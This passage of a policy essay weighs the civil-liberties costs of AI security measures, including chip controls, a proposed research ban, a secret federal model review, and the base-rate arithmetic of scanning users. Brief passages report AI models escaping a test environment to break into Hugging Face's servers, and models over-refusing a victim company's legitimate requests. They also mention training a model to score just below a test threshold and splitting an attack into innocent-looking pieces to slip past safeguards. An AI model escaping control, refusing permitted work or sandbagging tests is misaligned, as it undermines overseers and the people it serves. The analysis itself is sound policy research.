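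Supporters of chip controls reply that home computers are very poor substitutes for data centres. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate that training one frontier model on home devices would take 5 to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, linked together. It adds that the largest successful training run spread over different places reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, even with proper AI chips. This is reassuring about frontier models, but the draft's limits are far lower. If a frontier model takes 10^26 operations, 0.1% of that is 10^23, ten times the level at which the draft requires approval.

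Lower limits also need more intrusive detection. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city, and satellites can detect its substations and waste heat. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. To find groups of chips that small, the authors propose using sales records, payments to owners who hand chips over, informers, and police who pose as buyers or sellers.

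Scher and colleagues warn that if algorithms kept improving, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor all those computers and write that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable". They would therefore stop the improvement by banning the research behind it.

### Banning the research

The ban would cover better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many places, and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. Governments would have to forbid anyone to fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal if it did not make AI more capable in general.

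That boundary is hard to draw. *Article VIII*, the version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is broader. It restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that makes AI more efficient to develop or use, and any research into AI other than machine learning. A student who retrained a chatbot to run on less electricity might fall under it. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the same website, warns readers not to treat these first drafts as "confident or authoritative".

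To enforce the ban, each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in nearby fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics and monitor where they worked afterwards. Auditors from both countries would be stationed inside some organisations. The authors estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences. They hope to use "non-invasive measures", but also suggest that governments might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

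The interviews would be worst for people with ties to both countries. A researcher in California with parents in Shanghai would have to answer Chinese officials' questions about work that an American company considered secret. The United States could send an observer to watch for misconduct, but the observer could do little to protect the parents.

Scher and colleagues name several American precedents, including patent secrecy orders, deemed export rules and the old controls on cryptography. They say these show that such restrictions are feasible, not that they work. A truly worldwide ban would avoid the foreign competition that undermined the cryptography controls, but the constitutional problem would remain, because a ban on publishing AI research would be a prior restraint. A treaty would not remove this problem. In the leading opinion in *Reid v. Covert* (1957), four Supreme Court justices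 wrote that no international agreement can free the government from constitutional limits.

### Who would control the monitors

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse a system that concentrates chips in a few places and tracks researchers. They mainly reply that continuing on the current course would be worse for liberty. They argue that if nobody can control a superintelligence, everyone will die and so lose their rights too. If somebody can control it, they expect that it will probably be a private company, which would give perhaps one to ten people more power than any government has ever had. They also point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and inspects nuclear plants.

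The first argument is strong if one accepts that superintelligence is coming soon and that a ban would stop it. The authors consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. The point about existing surveillance is much weaker, because the bulk collection of phone records achieved so little.

Critics of Bostrom's idea doubt that officials would use such power as intended. A state that can prevent a catastrophe will not necessarily do so. Economists have long considered farm subsidies wasteful, for example, but most countries keep them because they benefit a small, well-organised group. A government that could watch everyone would also be tempted to look for other offences, with the equipment already in place. Someone who wanted to do great harm would have a reason to seek a job in the monitoring agency. People who knew that officials were watching would be less willing to explore strange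 or unpopular ideas, even if the officials were honest.

Defenders answer that the danger may be temporary, so strict monitoring could be too, and that the monitoring could cover only a few activities. The draft does leave most of daily life unmonitored, and it would not require anyone to wear a tag. Its authors suggest some conditions for lifting the ban, such as a several-year record of solving safety problems.

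But the draft puts few limits on the United States and China, which would run the ban. Only governments could use its procedure for settling disputes. A researcher could ask the technical body to clarify or change the definition of restricted work, but could not appeal against the answer. In an emergency the head of that body could tighten the restrictions immediately for 30 days. Loosening them permanently would require both the United States and China to agree, so either could keep the ban in place after the other thought the danger had passed. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or destroy its large groups of chips. If it then tried to build a superintelligence, the other members could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

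## Secret government review of new models and the advantage of large firms

In the summer of 2026 the US government began reviewing new American models before their release, under rules it has refused to publish. The draft treaty on superintelligence, by contrast, would make its limits public. The review collects little information about the public, because officials mostly examine a company's unreleased product. The risk to civil liberties is that officials could punish a developer that displeases them, and that outsiders could find out little about it.

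### The text of Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces it to April, when Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities. The order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency. The Commerce Department has only an advisory role. The agencies had 60 days to set up the following procedure:

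1. They build a classified benchmark, a set of tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director decides which models have reached that level, after consulting other officials.
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with anyone else.
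4. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", which get the model early so that they can make critical infrastructure more secure.

The NSA is a sensible judge of a model's hacking ability, since few organisations know more about hacking. But the agency also breaks into foreign computers, and a model that finds unknown software flaws would help it do that. The order requires "appropriate" limits on how the government uses the models it receives but leaves the details to the framework, so the public cannot tell whether the NSA may use an unreleased model for spying.

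The 30-day limit also covers only the period before the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no deadline for releasing it to everyone else.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but another clause preserves every power departments already have under other laws, including export controls. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer could not sue merely because officials had ignored section 3(c).

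### What happened in June

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers to issue the directive on foreign users that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, says in its *Complaint* (2026) that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and that nobody had used this export power to control access to an AI model before.

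The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees inside the United States, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. A foreign engineer could therefore lose access to a model they had helped build. The department gave no public reason at the time. Later accounts described the concern as a narrow "jailbreak", a way to bypass a model's safeguards. After private negotiations, officials let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

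On 26 June OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company said such vetting should not become the norm, according to RANE (2026), a risk consultancy. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a wide launch.

These worries had a basis. In July, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. Five Democratic senators who criticised the government's methods wrote in August that it "cannot be passive" about such abilities.

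### The framework that nobody may read

The administration finished its framework by the 1 August deadline. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an unnamed White House official said that the government would not "broadcast" material to the public merely because it was unclassified.

On 4 August officials went through the framework at the White House with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose "national security risks", but doesn't define either term. It excludes open models and includes a provision that nothing in it restricts them after release. During the 30 days, the developer would keep the model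 in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log in detail who used it.

The access limits have a safety benefit because they apply to internal use, which often lasts for months before a company sells a new model. Nolan notes that many earlier oversight proposals did not cover this period. The logs also put staff under closer watch, and staff cannot read the text that determines whether officials may see the logs or treat an employee's nationality as a warning sign.

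Companies outside the meeting knew even less. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that unbriefed firms would not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. If so, secrecy would make the review less effective as well as less fair.

On 9 September, 28 organisations from both left and right, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accept that the government may have good reasons to withhold some portions but ask it to disclose the standards, requirements and structure. Americans for Responsible Innovation had already compared AI with banking, in which outside auditors know what counts as a violation even though they cannot see every customer's account.

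The five senators had sent nine questions on 4 August and requested answers within 30 days. They asked which laws the government was relying on, what notice a company would get, and how it could present evidence or appeal. In the seventh question, which has the most to do with free speech, they asked what legal authority officials use when they tell a developer, formally or informally, to change a model, particularly if they mention export controls as the alternative. A company might accept such a change without telling its users. In October two Democratic senators asked about the industry's influence on the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

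### The lawsuit and the reasons for secrecy

Protect Democracy requested the records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and sued four agencies on 1 September. It argued that it needed the records quickly because developers release new models every few weeks, so information about one round of reviews would soon be out of date. It did not ask for the classified benchmark. After talks with the government, it narrowed the request to the framework's text, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE (a government clearinghouse for software flaws), the names of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

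The government refused everything on 30 October, despite the September agreement that The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index that officials supplied:

| Records withheld | Pages | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberations |
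| A draft of the executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Presidential communications, deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The case for secrecy is strongest for the partners' names. Hackers who knew which organisations had an unreleased model would know where to try to steal it. The government also said that the names came from confidential customer lists, and companies might stop supplying such lists if officials published them. There is a similar case for keeping the benchmark secret, because a developer that knew the tests could train a model to score just below the threshold.

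These arguments are much weaker for the framework itself. A rule about how long a review lasts, or how a company can appeal, would be of little use to a hacker. The first exemption the government cited covers only properly classified information, but in August the White House official referred to the framework as unclassified. Officials may classify a document after someone has requested it if they follow stricter procedures, so the two positions may be consistent, but a court would want an explanation.

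The index also shows that officials sent an average of more than two messages a week about trusted partners over those 12 weeks, so the system was in regular use. The only record they identified on legal authority was a draft from nine days before Trump signed the order. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by 6 November, and no release of the framework had been reported by early December.

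### Whether the review works as a licence

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government has created a licensing system without calling it one. Writing on the subject again in October, in the online journal Lawfare, he asked which models the framework covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). In his view, no single step amounts to a licence, but together the steps do. Officials set the standard, choose who gets a model early and approve its general release. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic, so its consent is weak evidence that the system is voluntary.

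Some conservatives agree. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, called the order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought it might be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything the Biden administration had done. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected mainly that the order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency has to publish a draft and answer comments.

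*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more favourable. It treats the disclaimer as a sincere rejection of an "FDA for AI", and values the benchmark because any sound review system would need a way to measure when a model had become dangerous. Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

Officials showed in June that they can stop a model quickly. Whether they would punish a company for declining a review is still unproven, because the June directive came before the framework existed and no outsider knows whether any company has declined. Companies may feel pressure to accept review even so. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that could not ban books but sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded them that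 it could recommend prosecution. A police officer followed up to ask what they had done, and the distributors withdrew the books. The Court held that this was an unconstitutional system of prior restraint, although every withdrawal was nominally voluntary.

A developer could use that precedent only if courts treated its model as speech, a question they have not decided, and if it were willing to sue the officials who would review its next model. The threat could therefore influence developers for years without a case reaching a judge.

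### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Anthropic did go to court over another security power, the government's authority to designate a company a supply-chain risk. It had asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and gave Anthropic the designation, which can shut a supplier out of government work. Congress created such powers mainly to keep government systems free of equipment that an enemy might have sabotaged.

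The Pentagon had a serious argument, because an army needs to know that its tools will work in a war, and a supplier that can change its model or object to a mission is less dependable. Nobody has a right to a defence contract, and officials could have bought a different model. But they went further by issuing the designation, which also marked Claude as dangerous for other government suppliers to use.

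In August 2026 a federal judge in California called the government's actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The court found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

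The two rulings concern different statutes, so both could survive, and together they would leave developers poorly protected. Every company that runs a closed model can influence it, and uses that ability to repair faults and block misuse. If that ability is enough for a designation, officials have grounds to designate any of these companies and can choose which. The company they chose in this case had publicly refused to let its model be used to monitor Americans. Competitors have to take that into account when deciding whether to set a similar limit, or to criticise the government while their next model is under review.

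Conner's more extreme example is that, without published criteria, an administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. He offers no evidence that anyone has done this, but outsiders currently have no way to check.

### How large firms might benefit

Critics often claim that security rules help established companies. AEI, a conservative think tank, warns that licensing could become "a competitive moat". The claim combines several effects, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

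One advantage large firms have is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If lawyers, security staff and test reports cost $5 million a year whatever a company's size, they take 10% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million and 0.01% of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion. Real costs rise somewhat with size, but in banking they still take a larger share of small firms' budgets. The Government Accountability Office found in 2020 that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act cost each of the three smallest banks in its sample about 2% of operating expenses, and each of the three largest less than 1%. The identity checks proposed for cloud providers could have a similar effect.

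The best measurements of what this does to a market come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg recorded which outside companies supplied advertising, traffic measurement and other services to more than 27,000 websites, before and after that date. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the market shares:

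HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Ten suppliers with 10% of the market each give a concentration index of 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. If three of them disappear and the other seven share the market equally, the index rises to about 0.14, even if none of the seven has gained a customer. Similarly, shortly after the GDPR took effect, websites were using about 15% fewer suppliers, and concentration had risen by about 17%. Websites mostly dropped small suppliers and kept Google and Facebook.

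The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising, the category regulators examined most closely. The study mainly compared one period with another, so other changes in the market could have contributed. Christian Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that Google lost less business than its competitors and gained market share.

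A second kind of harm is that some companies never start. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of the apps and that the number of new apps then fell by half. Many of the lost apps had hardly any users, but nobody can predict which new apps will succeed, so some of those that never appeared would probably have been popular.

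The GDPR applies to companies of almost every size and regulates personal data, which these businesses depended on. The studies are therefore good evidence that a broad rule can concentrate a market, but they cannot be used to predict the effect of a rule that covers only a handful of AI developers.

Early knowledge of the rules is a more direct advantage. The largest companies saw the framework in August. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that smaller and open-source companies were generally left out, and Stan (2026) makes this complaint in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A company that knows the threshold can plan its training runs, security and launch date around it. Tom Chavez, who starts and invests in technology companies, stated in a declaration published by Protect Democracy (2026) that in more than 25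 years he had never before had to make such decisions under federal rules he could not read.

The value of this advantage is unclear. Axios reported that companies with less advanced models would probably fall outside the framework, and open models are exempt. Being exempt helps a company that is trying to catch up. But Nolan found open-source developers who worry that business customers will prefer a closed model that the government has examined. No published data yet show whether customers are doing so.

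Privileged access to restricted models could matter more. A software company that gets a powerful model early can find and repair flaws in its products while its competitors wait. In June the trusted partners regained Mythos 5 four days before the government lifted the controls, and GPT-5.6 remained restricted for about 12 days. These leads were short, but they could recur with every important release. The partners came from confidential customer lists, so a firm that was not already a customer of a large AI company may have had no chance of being chosen.

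There is a good security reason for early access. The companies that maintain the software running hospitals and power stations need to repair it before criminals get the same model, and these companies are often large. The AI companies' own verified-access programmes can also favour large firms. Publishing the criteria and letting firms apply would keep most of the security benefit and let a small security firm ask why it was refused.

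The last advantage is influence over the drafting. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic submitted edits to the draft framework in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). The White House said it was consulting "many more" companies. Officials need technical advice, and these companies know the models best. But the government has withheld the final text and released no earlier draft, so outsiders can't tell what changes the three companies requested or whether they got them.

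Anthropic said it would revise a bill it had been circulating in Congress after the confidential draft became public. Politico published the draft on 16 October. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would have required no licence for the people who evaluate models and would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Critics could object only because someone had leaked the text, and the three companies' edits to the White House framework have had no such scrutiny.

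Security powers can also hurt the largest companies. The government took its harshest actions against Anthropic, and OpenAI objected to the process that delayed its launch. Chinese developers may have gained more than any American company. The five senators noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension. They also wrote that the company attacked by OpenAI's escaped models needed a Chinese model to investigate the break-in, because American models refused too many of its requests.

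### State laws that spare small developers

Supporters of regulation reply that lawmakers can avoid the GDPR's mistake by exempting small companies, and three states have done so. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. All of them must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but the law's main duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to those that also earn more than $500 million a year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold but requires reports within 72 hours. The maximum fine starts at $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

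Illinois has passed a similar law. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028.

Under these laws the largest firms have most of the duties, and a start-up that adapts someone else's model has almost none. The $5 million compliance bill in the earlier example would be at most 1% of revenue for any company above the threshold. The rules are also public, so a growing company can prepare for them. They involve hardly any surveillance of individuals, because the state asks companies how they manage risk and what has gone wrong.

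Thresholds can discourage firms from growing. In 2016 Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen showed that unusually many French firms stopped at 49 employees because a set of labour rules began at 50. An AI company is less likely to turn away customers to stay below $500 million in revenue, since the growth is worth far more than the cost of an audit. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion within a year without selling anything. Such a company could afford several training runs above 10^26 operations while escaping the heaviest duties. California reduces this gap by placing lighter duties on every developer above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue.

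### What the pending bills would let officials demand

Congress could replace the secret framework with a statute, as Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends, because a later president could undo an executive order as easily as this one made it. The proposals differ in how much power they would give officials over a model:

| Measure | What officials could demand | Position in early December 2026 |
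|---|---|---|
| Order 14409 | Nothing by itself; developers may offer up to 30 days' access | In use |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | That large AI companies keep the ability to shut down or suspend their most advanced models | Proposed |
| Senate negotiators' draft | That a developer not release a model the government considers unsafe | Draft |
| Anthropic's draft | That a developer not release a model, if a court finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Under revision |
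| California, New York and Illinois laws | Published safety frameworks and incident reports, with audits in Illinois | California's in force; the others start in 2027 |

The House bill would place little burden on makers of closed models, because they can already stop serving a model, as Anthropic did within ninety minutes. At the maximum daily rate, its penalties would reach $600 million in a month, which few small companies could survive. Developers of open models could not keep a shutdown switch, so the bill might favour companies that never publish their weights. The power to order a shutdown is separate from the duty to keep a switch, and it needs its own rules on who may give the order, on what evidence, and for how long.

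The Senate draft would give officials that kind of power directly. It could prevent a disaster that a voluntary review would miss, since a reckless developer can opt out. It would also be a prior restraint if courts decided that models are speech. A vague definition of "unsafe" in the final text would let officials block a model for its political answers and cite security as the reason.

Anthropic's draft protects developers best and would be the hardest for officials to use, because they would have to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, perhaps before anyone had fully tested the model. A developer whose product might be blocked has an obvious interest in a high standard, although it would also protect a small competitor that the government disliked.

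Conner proposes a compromise in which officials could restrict a model temporarily but would have to disclose the restriction and defend it in court, and Congress might be able to override it. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman and co-sponsor of a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency, rather than the national security agencies, to oversee frontier models. That would make routine secrecy harder to justify, though the agency would still need the NSA's advice on hacking.

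Courts would have to rule quickly for any right to challenge such controls to be useful. The June controls lasted 18 days, so a judge who took a month to hear Anthropic's objections would have ruled after the models were back on sale.

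## Whether the intrusions are proportionate

American judges have no general proportionality test, and most of the nine measures have never come before a European court that applies one. The test's four steps (aim, suitability, necessity and balance) are still a fair way to compare measures as different as a phone database and a chip tracker. *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023) cites a study in which legal experts' existing policy views seemed to influence what they judged proportionate. Judging each step separately doesn't remove that bias, but it lets readers who disagree see which step they first dispute.

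| Measure | People watched | Data taken | Known yield | Known harm | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography controls | A few dozen researchers, later software companies | Papers, patent and export applications | Few papers changed; intelligence gains secret | Withheld research, a three-year criminal investigation, weaker products | Courts and Congress's expert committee, slowly |
| Bulk phone records | Nearly everyone with a phone | Numbers, times and lengths of calls | One unknown suspect; no concrete difference to any threat to the US | Broken rules, probable chilling effect | Secret court, then an expiry date |
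| China Initiative | Mainly people with ties to China | Grant forms, travel, devices, finances | Some spies and thieves convicted | Lost jobs, failed prosecutions, widespread fear | Trial judges, later internal policy |
| Chip location checks | Chip owners, mostly companies | Which chip answered, when, and how far away it could be | None published | None recorded | Limits in a bill close to passage |
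| Identity checks on compute | Large or foreign cloud customers | Identity, ownership, computing used | Too early to know | Too early to know | Size thresholds, licensing rules |
| Monitoring of conversations | Everyone who uses the service | Text of conversations | A hacking campaign, a stalker, fraud networks | Strangers read private chats; wrong referrals uncounted | Mostly the company's own policy |
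| Controls on open models | Developers; in some proposals, downloaders | Licence applications or download records | None; no general control in force | None yet | Possibly the First Amendment |
| Worldwide training ban | Owners of large chip groups, AI researchers | Chip locations, code, training data, interviews | None; not adopted | None yet | Few limits on the two leading states |
| Secret review of new models | A few developers and their staff | Unreleased models, access logs | Not published | Launch delays; outsiders cannot read the rules | A disclaimer in the order, a pending records lawsuit |

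The gaps in the lower rows are not evidence of safety or of failure. The phone records programme looked harmless for years because nobody outside it could see the mistakes. The secret review has a more basic problem, because European courts ask whether a measure has a basis in clear law before they reach the four steps, and a developer cannot foresee the effect of a framework it is not allowed to read.

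### How much AI adds to the danger

Preventing attacks is a legitimate aim, but how much intrusion it can justify depends on how much AI adds to the danger. The evidence on that is much firmer for hacking than for biological attacks.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, found in February 2026 that criminals and state-linked hackers were already using AI, mostly to speed up familiar kinds of attack. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the flaws in real software. The experts could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more. They also thought AI systems still failed at long attacks without human help, as TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans* reported.

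That last finding is out of date. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger defences than those in its earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into the network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken in. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

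AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and an error in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A well-defended company would be a harder target. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware, success on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any in the top category. Still, many clinics and town councils also have nobody watching their networks at night. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the AISI test by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

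In biology, AI has done better on written tasks than in the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone.

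*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such help carries over to physical work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 people could also use leading AI models with their safety filters off. Four of those 77 finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

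The AI users did get further through most of the individual steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI slightly reducing the chance of success or doubling it.

The models have improved since the trial. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations for one central task. Only 29 of the 77 AI users ended up with the right materials and method, and 12 of those succeeded. Many of the others failed before their manual skill mattered, partly because the AI gave them bad advice. The 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial today might well find a larger benefit. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit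 Knowledge” Barrier*, add that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

Others doubt how much any of these tests reveal about actual attacks. Turner (2026), who has worked on biological defence for about 15 years, examines in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* how far such evaluations are from estimating real-world risk. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned in October that AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons (CNA, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, 2026), but he also said the outcome he feared had not yet happened (EconoTimes, *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*, 2026).

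The expected harm is the number of people who try, multiplied by their chance of success and by the deaths a success would cause. AI could raise all three. The trials measure something close to the chance of success, and only for beginners. Nobody has good figures for how many people try, which is the number that matters most to a plan for finding plotters among ordinary users.

Both dangers are serious enough to satisfy the first step, but some measures have moved away from the aim that justified them. Most of the China Initiative's research cases concerned disclosure forms rather than spying, and some of the arguments against Chinese open models are about American companies' revenue.

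### What happens when the target is rare

Suitability asks whether a measure helps at all. For any system that flags people, much of the answer depends on how many of those it examines are guilty to begin with:

chance that a flag is right = guilty people flagged ÷ (guilty people flagged + innocent people flagged)

Suppose an AI company has 100 million users, 100 of whom are plotting an attack. Its software detects 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which would be an excellent result.

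1. It flags 99 of the 100 plotters.
2. It also flags 0.1% of the other 99,999,900 users, which is about 100,000 innocent people.
3. About one flag in 1,000 is right.

Now suppose that cloud providers use a much cruder system to check 2,000 large compute customers, five of whom are breaking the rules. The system detects 90% of violators and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

1. It flags four or five of the violators.
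2. It also flags 2% of the other 1,995 customers, which is about 40 innocent ones.
3. About one flag in ten is right.

The second system is 20 times as likely to flag an innocent customer, but its flags are about 100 times as likely to be right, because one in 400 of the customers it screens is guilty, compared with one in a million users in the first system. Better software can't easily make up that difference. For one flag in ten to be right among the 100 million users, the company would need to cut its false alarms from one innocent user in 1,000 to roughly one in 110,000.

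Officials should therefore look where offenders are relatively common, such as among buyers of smuggled chips. For the same reason, a flag from mass scanning can't by itself justify an arrest, a search or a dismissal. Narrowing the search by ancestry doesn't solve the problem, because spies are very rare among scientists of Chinese descent too. Investigators who single out these scientists will still mostly find innocent people, and will also have discriminated against them.

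Mass scanning can still be useful, because a flag raises the chance that a user is a plotter from one in a million to one in a thousand. Spending ten minutes on each of the 100,000 flags would occupy about nine trained reviewers for a year. If they correctly dismissed 99% of the innocent users and kept 90% of the plotters, about 1,000 innocent people and 89 plotters would remain, or one plotter in every 12 people. A police force could look into that many people discreetly.

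Whether this is worth doing depends on what happens to the people flagged. If each follow-up cost $1,000 in staff time and distress, finding one plotter would cost about $1 million. American regulators typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so stopping a plot that would have killed one person would justify the expense. If each follow-up did $500,000 of damage, as it might if it ended someone's career, the cost would be about $500 million, and the plot would have to threaten at least 50 lives.

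Chatham House's *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism* (2019) takes a similar position on less private material, arguing that automated analysis of certain types of public data is not wrong in principle if the law sensibly limits what officials may do with the results. Scanning private conversations would need a stronger case. Janjeva and colleagues report that intelligence analysts consider a missed threat the worst error and accept more false alarms when time is short and lives are at stake. However, a company scans conversations every day, not just during an emergency, so false alarms accumulate. If software re-examined everyone each month and wrongly flagged a different 0.1% each time, it would flag about 1.2 million innocent people in a year while looking for the same 100 plotters.

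The 99% detection rate is also generous, because plotters hide what they are doing. The state-backed hackers who used Claude split their attack into innocent-looking pieces, and the most careful plotters would run an open model at home. A reviewer may also make the same mistakes as the software, since both could flag a novelist's convincing murder scene.

No AI company has published the figures needed to replace these invented ones. OpenAI reports how many people it refers to the police but not what the police find. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic flagged five uses of Claude for biological work with possible weapons applications between December 2025 and August 2026, but does not claim that any of those users meant harm. Companies could publish yearly totals of flags, reviews, referrals and outcomes without identifying anyone.

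The phone records programme was the hardest of the older programmes to justify at this step, because investigators could have got nearly all the useful information another way. The cryptography controls could not stop foreign suppliers, and controls on open models face the same difficulty with Chinese developers.

### Checking one fact without seeing the rest

A measure fails the necessity step if something less intrusive would work as well. Janjeva and colleagues report that some scholars think this step protects rights better than the final weighing because it forces officials to consider alternatives.

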